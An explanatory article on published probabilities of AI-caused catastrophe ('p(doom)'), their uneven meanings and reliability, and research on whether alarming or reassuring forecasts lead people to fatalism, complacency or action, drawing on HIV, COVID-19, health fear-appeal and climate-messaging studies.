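# How forecasts of AI catastrophe or safety change what people do: fatalism, complacency and motivation

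## What are doom and optimism forecasts, and how could they change behavior?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term began as internet-forum shorthand around 2009. It reached newspapers in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous computer scientists began to warn publicly about the technology. Researchers, executives and professional forecasters now routinely give such estimates, which range from well under 1% to over 99%.

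A doom forecast is a published high probability of AI catastrophe, or a flat prediction of one. An optimistic forecast is a published low probability, or a prediction that dangerous AI is far off. A student who hears that catastrophe is 95% likely might decide that a career in AI safety is pointless, and a company that hears 0.1% might cut its testing budget. Whether people respond this way is a separate question from whether the forecasts are right, and it is hard to study, partly because the published probabilities do not all measure the same thing.

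### One label, several questions

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists three recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who heads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), thought the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

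Williams's 70% applies only if nobody intervenes, so it doesn't show that Williams is the most worried. Someone who gives that estimate but thinks intervention is likely could have an overall estimate well below Irving's.

Forecasts differ in the outcome they describe, as well as in the period and the condition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This figure often appears in lists of extinction estimates, but it could include a disaster from which people recover. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three estimates that could each be taken as his p(doom). He put AI takeover at 22%, the death of most humans at 20%, and the chance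 that humanity somehow ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%.

A forecast may also reflect other experts' views as well as the forecaster's own. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a figure of over 50% in 2024 as his personal impression, and 10% to 20% after taking other experts' views into account. He has also called anyone's estimate a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

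### The current range

Among well-known individuals, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had one of the lowest estimates in 2024, at below 0.01%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has one of the highest, which Axios gives as 99.99%. His earlier estimate of 99.9%, reported by Business Insider, covered the next hundred years.

Polls of groups are more informative, though their questions are worded differently. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit of their field and agreed to publication. That spring, a standing panel of AI experts gave the estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard book talk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the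 best-known survey of AI researchers in the fall of 2023. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots, one of the questions from that survey.

| Who answered | When | Outcome, period and condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
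| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Book-talk audience (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026, before the talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% band |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Fall 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date, no condition | Median 5%, mean 16% |
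| Language models (Kauk) | November 2026 | Same wording as for the researchers | Median 10% |

People who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the 25% describes opinion within an already worried group. Even there, answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The expert panel's figures cover only deaths. They would exclude a permanent loss of human control without deaths but include a catastrophe that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild, so they could be higher or lower than p(doom). The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares list that self-selection among the reasons not to compare their result with the researchers' 5%, along with the "unimpeded" clause, the answer bands and more than two years of AI progress between the polls.

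The 5% figure is now dated, though people still quote it as if it were current. The researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk notes that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to three times the median. Another question in the same survey asked about "extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as the example. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median for that question was also 5%, but the mean was only 9%. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey series, conducted another round in 2024 and says the results are forthcoming.

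*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey, with 4,260 usable responses collected in the summer of 2024, but it contains no probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities of catastrophe because they think it hides uncertainty and shuts out other ways of framing the risk. Asked an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk; malicious use, misuse and misinformation all came higher. This does not contradict the 2023 result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which is already a problem.

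The language models' 10% should carry the least weight as a forecast. The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers', and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys. A person who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get the impression of a consensus that human experts do not have.

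Timelines, estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most work, vary just as much. The safety leaders' median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. They defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 from its experts in April and May 2026. Its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. Both dates cover only non-physical work and assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.

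Wording can move such dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that in the 2023 survey the median dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" were more than 69 years apart. But wording probably can't explain the gap between 2033 and 2050, since the group with the earlier date had to count physical jobs too. The later dates may also be too late. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before their survey closed in May, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

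### Do the numbers deserve any trust?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that all three fail here. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory. That works for asteroids, which obey known physics and whose smaller impacts astronomers can count, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgment, but forecasters' judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.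 A high-end expert and a low-end superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had money at stake in persuading one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record would not reveal a habit of overstating tiny risks. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates every rare danger, some of them enormously. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, under a standard scoring rule each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead. If they forecast the same events, the number would fall sharply but still be more than a person could make. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such a habit exists, because worried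 people are drawn to the subject and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in parts of the AI safety community.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies to this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, because a government that lets a technology rush ahead is also guessing about its harms and benefits. The stated guesses of many informed people are then often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. They also disprove the comfortable belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace has good evidence against the charge that worried people inflate the numbers, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

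That evidence answers the complaint about who took the survey, but not the deeper complaint that thousands of people can share a guess that has no basis. Grace doesn't claim that it does, and advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates and a reason for closer study. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither would set policy by the difference between 5% and 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or individuals using forecasts. They and Grace disagree about whether a rough guess should count at all when a government imposes burdens on people who reject it.

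Even an unreliable forecast can affect people, who can despair over a guess. They can also misunderstand what the speaker meant. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside an AI company may use "10%" as shorthand for deep uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside it think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

### Forecasting an outcome and forecasting what effort can change

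Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation post set off public alarm in September 2026, left out the essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" Even a carefully estimated p(doom) does not answer that question.

Suppose two forecasters both put p(doom) at 30%, and both see an even chance that governments will impose strict controls on AI. One thinks controls are useless, so the risk is 30% either way. The other puts the risk at 5% with controls and 55% without, which averages out to 30%. They have the same p(doom) but disagree about how much controls would reduce the risk, which is what a campaigner for controls would want to know. The campaign would be a waste of time on the first view and could be extremely valuable on the second.

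The campaigner needs two conditional forecasts, the probability of an outcome if a stated action is taken and the probability if it is not. Public statements usually give only one. Axios reports that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment. A listener still has to ask how much better things would go with more robust alignment, and what it would take to get it.

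The condition in the expert panel's pair of estimates, 2% and 10%, is that AI progress turns out to be slow for whatever reason, so the pair doesn't measure what deliberately slowing AI down would achieve. Progress might be slow because the technology reached its limits, and that world could differ in many ways from one where governments had held back technology that was ready. Estimating the effect of a deliberate slowdown requires a forecast that specifies one as its condition.

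### Four responses

A person who takes a forecast seriously may respond by giving up, gambling, relaxing or continuing to work. An alignment researcher who decides that the problem is hopeless and leaves the field has given up. Giving up often rests on fatalism, the belief that one's actions make little or no difference to the outcome. A person who expects ordinary safety work to fail may gamble on a drastic scheme that will probably make matters worse, because a slim chance of rescue looks better than none. A manager who reads that the risk is 1% and releases a new model without the last round of tests has relaxed. Yampolskiy, whose forecast is 99.99%, continues to work. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he says that people could not control a general superintelligence if they built one, and argues for a permanent ban on building it.

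Yampolskiy's example also shows that the probability alone does not determine how people respond. An unconditional 99.99% chance of doom leaves people almost nothing to work for, but a 99.99% chance of doom if we build the AI is a reason not to build it.

Any of these responses can make the forecast more or less accurate. If a warning of a 50% risk leads governments to adopt controls that work, the risk drops below 50%, and the forecaster may later look like an alarmist. If the same warning drives away the people who could have prevented the catastrophe, the risk goes up. A reassuring forecast can also raise the risk by making people careless. Forecasters therefore have to guess how others will react to danger before they can settle on a number. For example, some members of the expert panel expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of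 humanity.

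## When does a high chance of catastrophe make effort less worthwhile?

The idea that a settled outcome makes effort pointless is more than two thousand years old. Aristotle remarked that if everything happened by necessity, people would have no need to deliberate or take trouble. Later philosophers turned the remark into a puzzle about a sick person, which they called the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero's version, in *de Fato* (44 BC), is roughly that if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, even if you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

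The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes effort pointless. You may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. Chrysippus said that if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In another of his examples, translated in Ferreira (2012), someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of this, since the prediction depends on his guarding himself well. A low p(doom) can depend on people's efforts in the same way. If a forecaster says 2% because she expects thousands of people to keep testing AI systems, those people can't use her 2% as a reason to stop.

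The argument came back during the bombing of London in the Second World War. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) reports that Londoners would say either a bomb was going to kill you or it wasn't. In the first case precautions would fail, and in the second they were unnecessary, so there was no point in going to the shelter. Dummett answers that the shelter may be what saves you. He grants that, in a loose sense of "if", "if you take no precautions, you will survive" is true of everyone who in fact survives. But in that sense "if you take no precautions, you will die" can be true of the same person, provided that they do take precautions. So the first sentence cannot show that the precautions were useless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus's reply is right, but it is still unclear which step fails when the argument leaves fate out.

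Chrysippus did accept that some outcomes happen whatever one does. Cicero reports his example, that Socrates would die on a certain day. Ferreira describes Susanne Bobzien's objection that one reading of this passage gives the idle person a new excuse, since dying of this disease might be one of those outcomes. The excuse is worth considering when the forecast is a probability. Someone who hears that doom is 95% likely can't conclude that effort is pointless, but can reasonably ask how much of the 95% consists of futures in which the catastrophe happens whatever anyone does. The answer depends on how effort reduces the risk.

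### Three ways effort could reduce the risk

Suppose a safety project would fix one particular flaw in AI systems, and there is a 1% chance that this flaw, and nothing else, causes a catastrophe. The project then lowers p(doom) by one percentage point, whether from 90% to 89% or from 10% to 9%. Since the benefit is the same in both cases, a person who thinks of safety work this way has no reason to despair at 90% or relax at 10%. The model fails when the total risk is below 1%, because a project can't remove more risk than there is. It also assumes that fixing the flaw would be enough to prevent catastrophe in that 1% of cases, which is hard to believe of most projects.

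Effort might instead work like campaigning in an election. A thousand extra votes can decide a close race but rarely change the result of a landslide. Similarly, if nobody knows how much safety work the world needs, an extra year of it matters only if it brings the total past the amount needed. This is most likely when success and failure are about equally probable.

In a common model, each piece of work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Solving for p and differentiating gives dp/dL = p(1 − p), so a small addition to the log-odds raises the probability of success by about that addition times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

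Take a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds. At a 50% chance of success, it adds 2.5 percentage points. At 10% it adds 0.9 points, and at 1% only 0.1. At 99% it also adds only 0.1. Despair and complacency are the same effect at two ends of the scale: in both cases the outcome is so nearly settled that the project will rarely change it. Yampolskiy's 99.99%, taken as an unconditional forecast, and a forecast of 0.01%, slightly above LeCun's, would make the project equally futile. It would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. (A person could also keep score of their own achievements in log-odds, where the project counts for 0.1 at any level of risk, but that is a different question from how much likelier it makes survival.)

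Most published forecasts are not close to 0% or 100%. On this model, someone who moves from the AI researchers' median of 5% to the safety leaders' 25% should value the same project about four times as much. The project's value keeps rising until the risk reaches 50%, and even at 90% it is nearly twice what it was at 5%. So a forecaster who worries that high numbers will give people a good reason to quit should worry about a forecast of 99%, but hardly at all about one of 30%.

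The formula can mislead, though, because one p(doom) can average over very different possibilities. Suppose two researchers both say 50%. The first thinks aligning AI is moderately hard, so success and failure are equally likely. The second thinks it is either so easy that the chance of success is 99% or so hard that the chance is 1%, and has no idea which. In the first researcher's view, the project raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. In the second's view, it adds only about 0.1 points whether alignment is easy or hard, so the first researcher has about 25 times as much reason to do it.

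A third possibility is that the world faces several independent dangers and has to survive all of them. Removing one then helps only if none of the others causes a catastrophe. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the others have a combined chance of 10%, removing the first raises the chance of survival from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 percentage points. If the others have a combined chance of 90%, removing the first raises the chance of survival from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points.

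*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) uses this reasoning to explain why people might ignore social distancing. Staying away from friends only protects people who would not have caught the virus elsewhere, for instance while shopping for food. The benefit is therefore the chance of catching it from friends multiplied by the chance of not catching it elsewhere. A more infectious virus raises the first chance and lowers the second. If the second falls by a larger proportion than the first rises, distancing loses value as the virus becomes more infectious.

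When there are several dangers, a high total risk can justify some despair, but a low one doesn't justify complacency in the same way, because removing one danger brings nearly its full benefit when the others are small. The model is also more useful for deciding which danger to work on than for deciding whether to work at all. In the example with dangers of 20% and 90%, cutting the larger one to 10% would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 64 percentage points, and removing the smaller one would then add 18 points instead of 2. The larger danger may be large because nobody knows how to reduce it, but by this calculation, someone working on the smaller danger still has a strong interest in other people's success with the larger one.

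Nobody has measured which of these models fits AI safety work best, and the answer probably differs from project to project. Fixing one known flaw seems to fit the first model, making general progress on a problem of unknown difficulty the second, and working on one of several separate threats the third. The first model gives no reason to despair, and the other two give one only when the remaining risk is very high.

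### Rational fatalism

Economists use the term "rational fatalism" for doing less to avoid a harm because one believes that doing more would barely change the odds. They have studied it mostly in connection with disease. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, sets out a model in which people who believe that HIV is extremely infectious take more risks than people who believe it is somewhat less infectious.

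Suppose each unprotected sexual act carries a chance x of infection. The chance of escaping infection over n acts is (1 − x)^n, so the chance of infection is P = 1 − (1 − x)^n. Some of these acts are beyond a person's control. They may have already happened since the last negative test, or they may happen in the future because condoms break and not everyone can refuse a partner. When deciding about the rest, the person weighs the pleasure of another act against how much it adds to P.

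For someone with four unavoidable acts, a fifth adds x(1 − x)^4 to the chance of infection. This is the chance that the fifth act transmits the virus and the first four do not. If x is 10%, the fifth act adds 6.6 percentage points. At 20% it adds 8.2 points, so a somewhat more infectious virus is a reason for more caution. But at 50% it adds only 3.1 points, and at 90% less than a hundredth of a point, because the first four acts are almost certain to transmit the virus and giving up the fifth achieves almost nothing.

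If n is treated as continuous, the extra risk from slightly more sex is the derivative of P with respect to n, which is −(1 − x)^n ln(1 − x). The derivative of that expression with respect to x shows how the extra risk changes as the virus becomes more infectious. It equals (1 − x)^(n−1) [1 + n ln(1 − x)], which is positive while x is small and turns negative at x = 1 − exp(−1/n). Beyond that tipping point, a higher risk per act gives the person a reason to take more risks. The tipping point is 63% for one act and 22% for four, so people who think they can't avoid more exposure become fatalistic at a lower risk per act.

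This is the several-dangers model, except that a single belief about infectiousness now determines both the danger a person could remove and the danger that would remain, which were separate numbers before. News that makes the avoidable act look more dangerous therefore makes the unavoidable ones look more dangerous too. The model also doesn't require people to be selfish. Kerwin points out that it works equally well for someone who knows they have HIV and wants to protect a partner. If they believe the virus spreads very easily, they will assume the partner already has it.

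### What happened in Malawi and during COVID-19

Kerwin tested the model in the Zomba district of southern Malawi in 2012. The median person there thought a single unprotected act with an infected partner was nearly a thousand times as dangerous as it is. One school textbook mentioned the transmission risk only through the story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. In a randomly chosen half of 70 villages, interviewers told people the true average risk, which is about 10% a year for someone who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner, or roughly one in a thousand per act. The interviewers surveyed 1,503 people at the start and found 1,292 of them again one to four months later.

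The news lowered people's estimates of both the yearly risk and the risk per act by nearly 40 percentage points. On average, sexual activity rose by about 11%, as one would expect when people learn that something is safer than they thought. But in the tenth of the sample with the highest initial risk beliefs, sexual activity fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week. These people also became about 25 percentage points more likely to report that they had taken an HIV test since the first interview. Both changes are consistent with people learning that they might not be doomed. The fall was nearly three times as large among those with above-average sexual activity at the start, which fits the model, since more exposure means a lower tipping point.

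That tenth contained only 112 people, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Kerwin randomized the information but not people's initial beliefs, and the most frightened people were older and had been sexually active for longer than the others. The result held up when Kerwin adjusted for such differences, but the formula fit people's behavior less well. Behavior changed abruptly, at a believed risk of over 80% per act, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change and a much lower tipping point for anyone with many past acts. Kerwin suggests that people may use a cruder rule, on which exposure is harmless up to some limit and certain to infect beyond it. The trial is therefore better evidence that fatalism exists than that people follow the formula. It also did not test the model's prediction that bad news should have the opposite effect, because the interviewers did not tell anyone that HIV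 was more infectious than they thought.

The average alone would have shown a small rise and hidden the large fall. Kerwin, in *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, suggests that such opposite reactions help explain why people in Africa seem to respond so little to HIV risk. Studies of reactions to doom forecasts could have the same problem. A finding of no average effect might mean that nobody cared, or that some people worked harder while others gave up.

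Akesson and colleagues ran a similar experiment online in late March 2020, with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They told one group that a person with COVID-19 typically infects two others, and told a second group that the number is five. Both figures came from real studies. A third group received no figure and estimated, on average, that one person would infect about 29 others. The average estimate was 21 in the group told two and 26 in the group told five.

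More than nine in ten participants who had read "two" said they would avoid meeting people at high risk. Among those who had read "five", the share was about 2.5 percentage points lower. Akesson and colleagues estimate that for each additional person participants thought one case would infect, they became about 0.5 points less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk. They also became about 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often if the outbreak was still going on two months later. The effects on handwashing in the coming week and on working from home were in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

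This is weaker evidence than the Malawi trial. The effects are small, and the study measured people's stated intentions, not their behaviour. The conversion into units of belief assumes that the message changed intentions only by changing beliefs about infectiousness, but reading "five" also made people less optimistic about the future. Akesson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the message. It might also mean that general gloom, rather than reasoning that infection was unavoidable, made people less willing to take precautions.

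The experiment also did not reproduce the pattern from Malawi. Kerwin's model predicts that bad news will make people more careful if they initially think the risk is low, and fatalistic only if they think it is high. Akesson and colleagues split some of their participants into three groups by initial belief, and all three leaned toward fatalism on almost every question, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Either the model is missing something, or nearly everyone already thought the risk was high enough for bad news to make them fatalistic, which is possible given how much they overestimated the virus's infectiousness.

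In the same week, Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested a blunter message on 851 Americans. Some read an opinion piece that called the virus unstoppable, some read one that said social distancing was working in other countries, and the rest read nothing. The first piece made readers slightly more fatalistic, but they were no less willing to support distancing and lockdowns than the people who read nothing. The hopeful piece raised that support a little. Both pieces opened with the same alarming paragraph about the death toll, so fear may have offset the effect of fatalism on readers of the first. Across all participants, more fatalistic people were far less supportive of the measures, with a correlation of −0.78. But the two scales largely measured the same opinion, because the fatalism questionnaire asked whether social distancing was a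 good way to fight the virus.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Kerwin thinks the mechanism could apply to any condition that people see as all-or-nothing and incurable, and that they can't detect right away. An existential catastrophe is incurable by definition, and no test can show whether it has already become unavoidable. Kerwin concludes that the fatalism in Malawi came mostly from infections people expected in the future, since even those who saw no chance that they already had HIV reacted to the news. People in the AI industry can similarly see the danger as unavoidable, because they think that if they don't build the technology, someone else will.

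Imagine five companies that are each about to build a superintelligence, each with an independent chance x of causing a catastrophe. If one company drops out, the total risk falls by 6.6 percentage points when x is 10%, by 3.1 points when x is 50%, and by almost nothing when x is 90%. An executive could use this arithmetic to argue that the more dangerous the technology is, the less it matters whether their company stops.

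But the executive has made the idle argument's mistake by treating the other four companies' behavior as fixed. If x is 50% and all five stop, the risk falls from 97% to zero. For anyone who can influence all five, such as a government or a treaty negotiator, a higher x is a stronger reason to act, even though it makes stopping look futile to each company on its own. Even a single withdrawal reduces the risk by more than 3.1 points if it makes the others more willing to stop.

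The comparison fails in other ways, mostly because the harm is shared. A person in Malawi who takes fewer risks gets much of the benefit personally. Someone who spends a career on AI safety makes the sacrifice alone but shares the benefit with eight billion people. A purely selfish person would hardly ever find such a career worthwhile, whether p(doom) was 10% or 90%, because it would change their own chance of survival so little.

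People who care about everyone are in the opposite position, because the stakes are so large that tiny changes in probability matter. Suppose a career in safety would raise the chance of success by one in a hundred million when the odds are even. With eight billion lives at stake, that saves 80 lives on average. If the chance of success is only 1%, the log-odds model cuts the effect by a factor of 25, and the career still saves about three. The one-in-a-hundred-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one, which could be negative for someone whose research ends up speeding up dangerous AI. In this example, rational fatalism doesn't justify doing nothing, but it might justify doing something else. A person who could save ten lives by giving to a health charity should prefer AI safety at even odds and the charity at 1%.

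The value of effort also depends on how many people are already working on the problem. Few people work on AI safety compared with the number who build AI, so good projects probably remain undone, and a newcomer can add more than in a crowded field. Researchers who quit in despair leave better opportunities for those who stay, which could discourage some further departures. But if safety depends on solving several problems at once, each departure makes the remaining work less valuable, and more people would have reason to quit. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people who leave were duplicating others' work or doing something no one else will do.

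Finally, Kerwin could end some people's fatalism by replacing a wild overestimate with a measured number. No one can do that for p(doom), because nobody has measured it. Yet this uncertainty also gives a pessimist a reason to keep going. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the chance of success is 1%, but allows a 10% chance that the problem is easier than it looks and the chance of success is 50%. The project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds then raises the expected chance of success by about 0.34 percentage points, more than three times as much as it would if the researcher were certain of the 1%. Nearly three-quarters of that gain comes from the possibility that the researcher is too pessimistic.

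## Do frightening messages make people give up?

People can also give up without weighing probabilities. Someone who finds a doom forecast unbearable may stop reading about AI or decide that the forecaster is a crank. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1950s by giving people fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by describing a threat. Most of the experiments concern smoking, disease or dangerous driving. In the past few years, researchers have also run very large experiments about climate change, which, like AI risk, no one can remove alone.

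### When fear leads to action and when it leads to denial

Many of these researchers start from the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, calls it one of the most widely applied theories in the field.

In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the harm seems minor or unlikely, the person loses interest and carries on as before. If it seems both severe and likely, the person becomes frightened and considers whether anything can be done about it. This judgment of efficacy covers both response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that one could carry it out.

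Suppose a smoker reads a leaflet about lung cancer and believes it. If she also believes that quitting prevents cancer and that she is able to quit, the model predicts that she will try. If she thinks the damage is already done, or doubts she can quit because she has failed six times, she may try to reduce her fear instead. She might throw the leaflet away, remember a grandfather who smoked until he was 90, or get angry with the people who wrote it. Witte calls these reactions fear control, and calls dealing with the threat itself danger control.

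The model therefore predicts that a more frightening message helps when efficacy is high and harms when it is low. The same doom forecast could lead one reader to attend a campaign meeting and another to stop listening. By this reasoning, the worst warnings frighten people without telling them what to do, as Forlini complained Jacob Coxon's resignation post did.

Fear control differs from the rational fatalism in Kerwin's model of HIV risk, although both can end in inaction. A rational fatalist accepts the forecast, whereas a frightened person often rejects it because doing so relieves the fear. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking people how large they think the risk is, but not by counting who takes action.

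### What the health experiments found

Witte and Allen (2000) later tested the prediction in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, which pooled the results of many studies. They found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when paired with high-efficacy messages. Strong appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject. A defensive response isn't quite the same as giving up, though, since people can scoff at a warning and still follow its advice.

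Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples containing 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (an effect size of d = 0.29). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was closer to what the message recommended than about 61% of the comparison group.

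| Messages compared | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated act, such as exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
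| Very frightening rather than moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Frightening messages had roughly twice the effect when they included efficacy statements, as Witte would expect, but they still helped without them. Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. This is evidence against an old theory that people tune out messages that scare them too much. However, the comparison uses only 21 samples, and the confidence interval includes modest effects in either direction.

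Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their conclusion is about averages, and individual results vary enormously. In one pair of samples, with nearly 280 people in each, the threat had no effect without an efficacy statement and a large effect (0.81) with one. A small 1987 experiment on exercise found the opposite pattern, with an effect of 1.42 without an efficacy statement and −0.11 when the message assured people that they could exercise. Studies that included efficacy statements may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so comparing the two rows of the table provides weaker evidence than an experiment that varies efficacy directly.

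*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Only six qualified. A stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. When efficacy was low, a stronger threat tended to make behavior worse, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

Six studies can't settle much, but the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Most people who read a leaflet about smoking already believe that quitting helps. A leaflet that doesn't mention how to quit leaves that belief alone, while one that calls quitting useless contradicts it. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded only whether a message contained an efficacy statement, and many of the messages without one probably didn't mention the subject. Their 0.21 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of telling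 people that nothing works.

It may also be too optimistic a guide to AI warnings that offer no advice. Nearly everyone already knows that smokers should quit to lower their risk of lung cancer, but few people know what someone in an ordinary job, such as an accountant, should do about superintelligence. Leaving out advice probably matters more when the audience doesn't already know what to do.

Health psychologists continued to disagree about whether fear appeals work. In 2018 Kok and colleagues again argued that they work only in very rare cases, and drew at least seven published replies, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Part of the difficulty is that many experiments measure what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favorable effects on attitudes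 and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake.

Still, fear appeals can affect what people do as well as what they say. When Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed behavior separately, they found that messages stressing both the severity of the harm and the reader's own risk changed it, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.63 for the effect size. A forecast of AI catastrophe stresses both, if readers believe it.

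### Cheap acts and costly ones

Climate messages, like warnings about AI, ask people to act for a shared benefit, whereas health messages usually recommend something that protects the person who does it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

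The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. It did not increase average support for climate policies, such as carbon taxes, and it reduced support among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. Even skeptics, however, became more willing to share.

Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so the researchers also included a tedious task. Participants could screen up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group.

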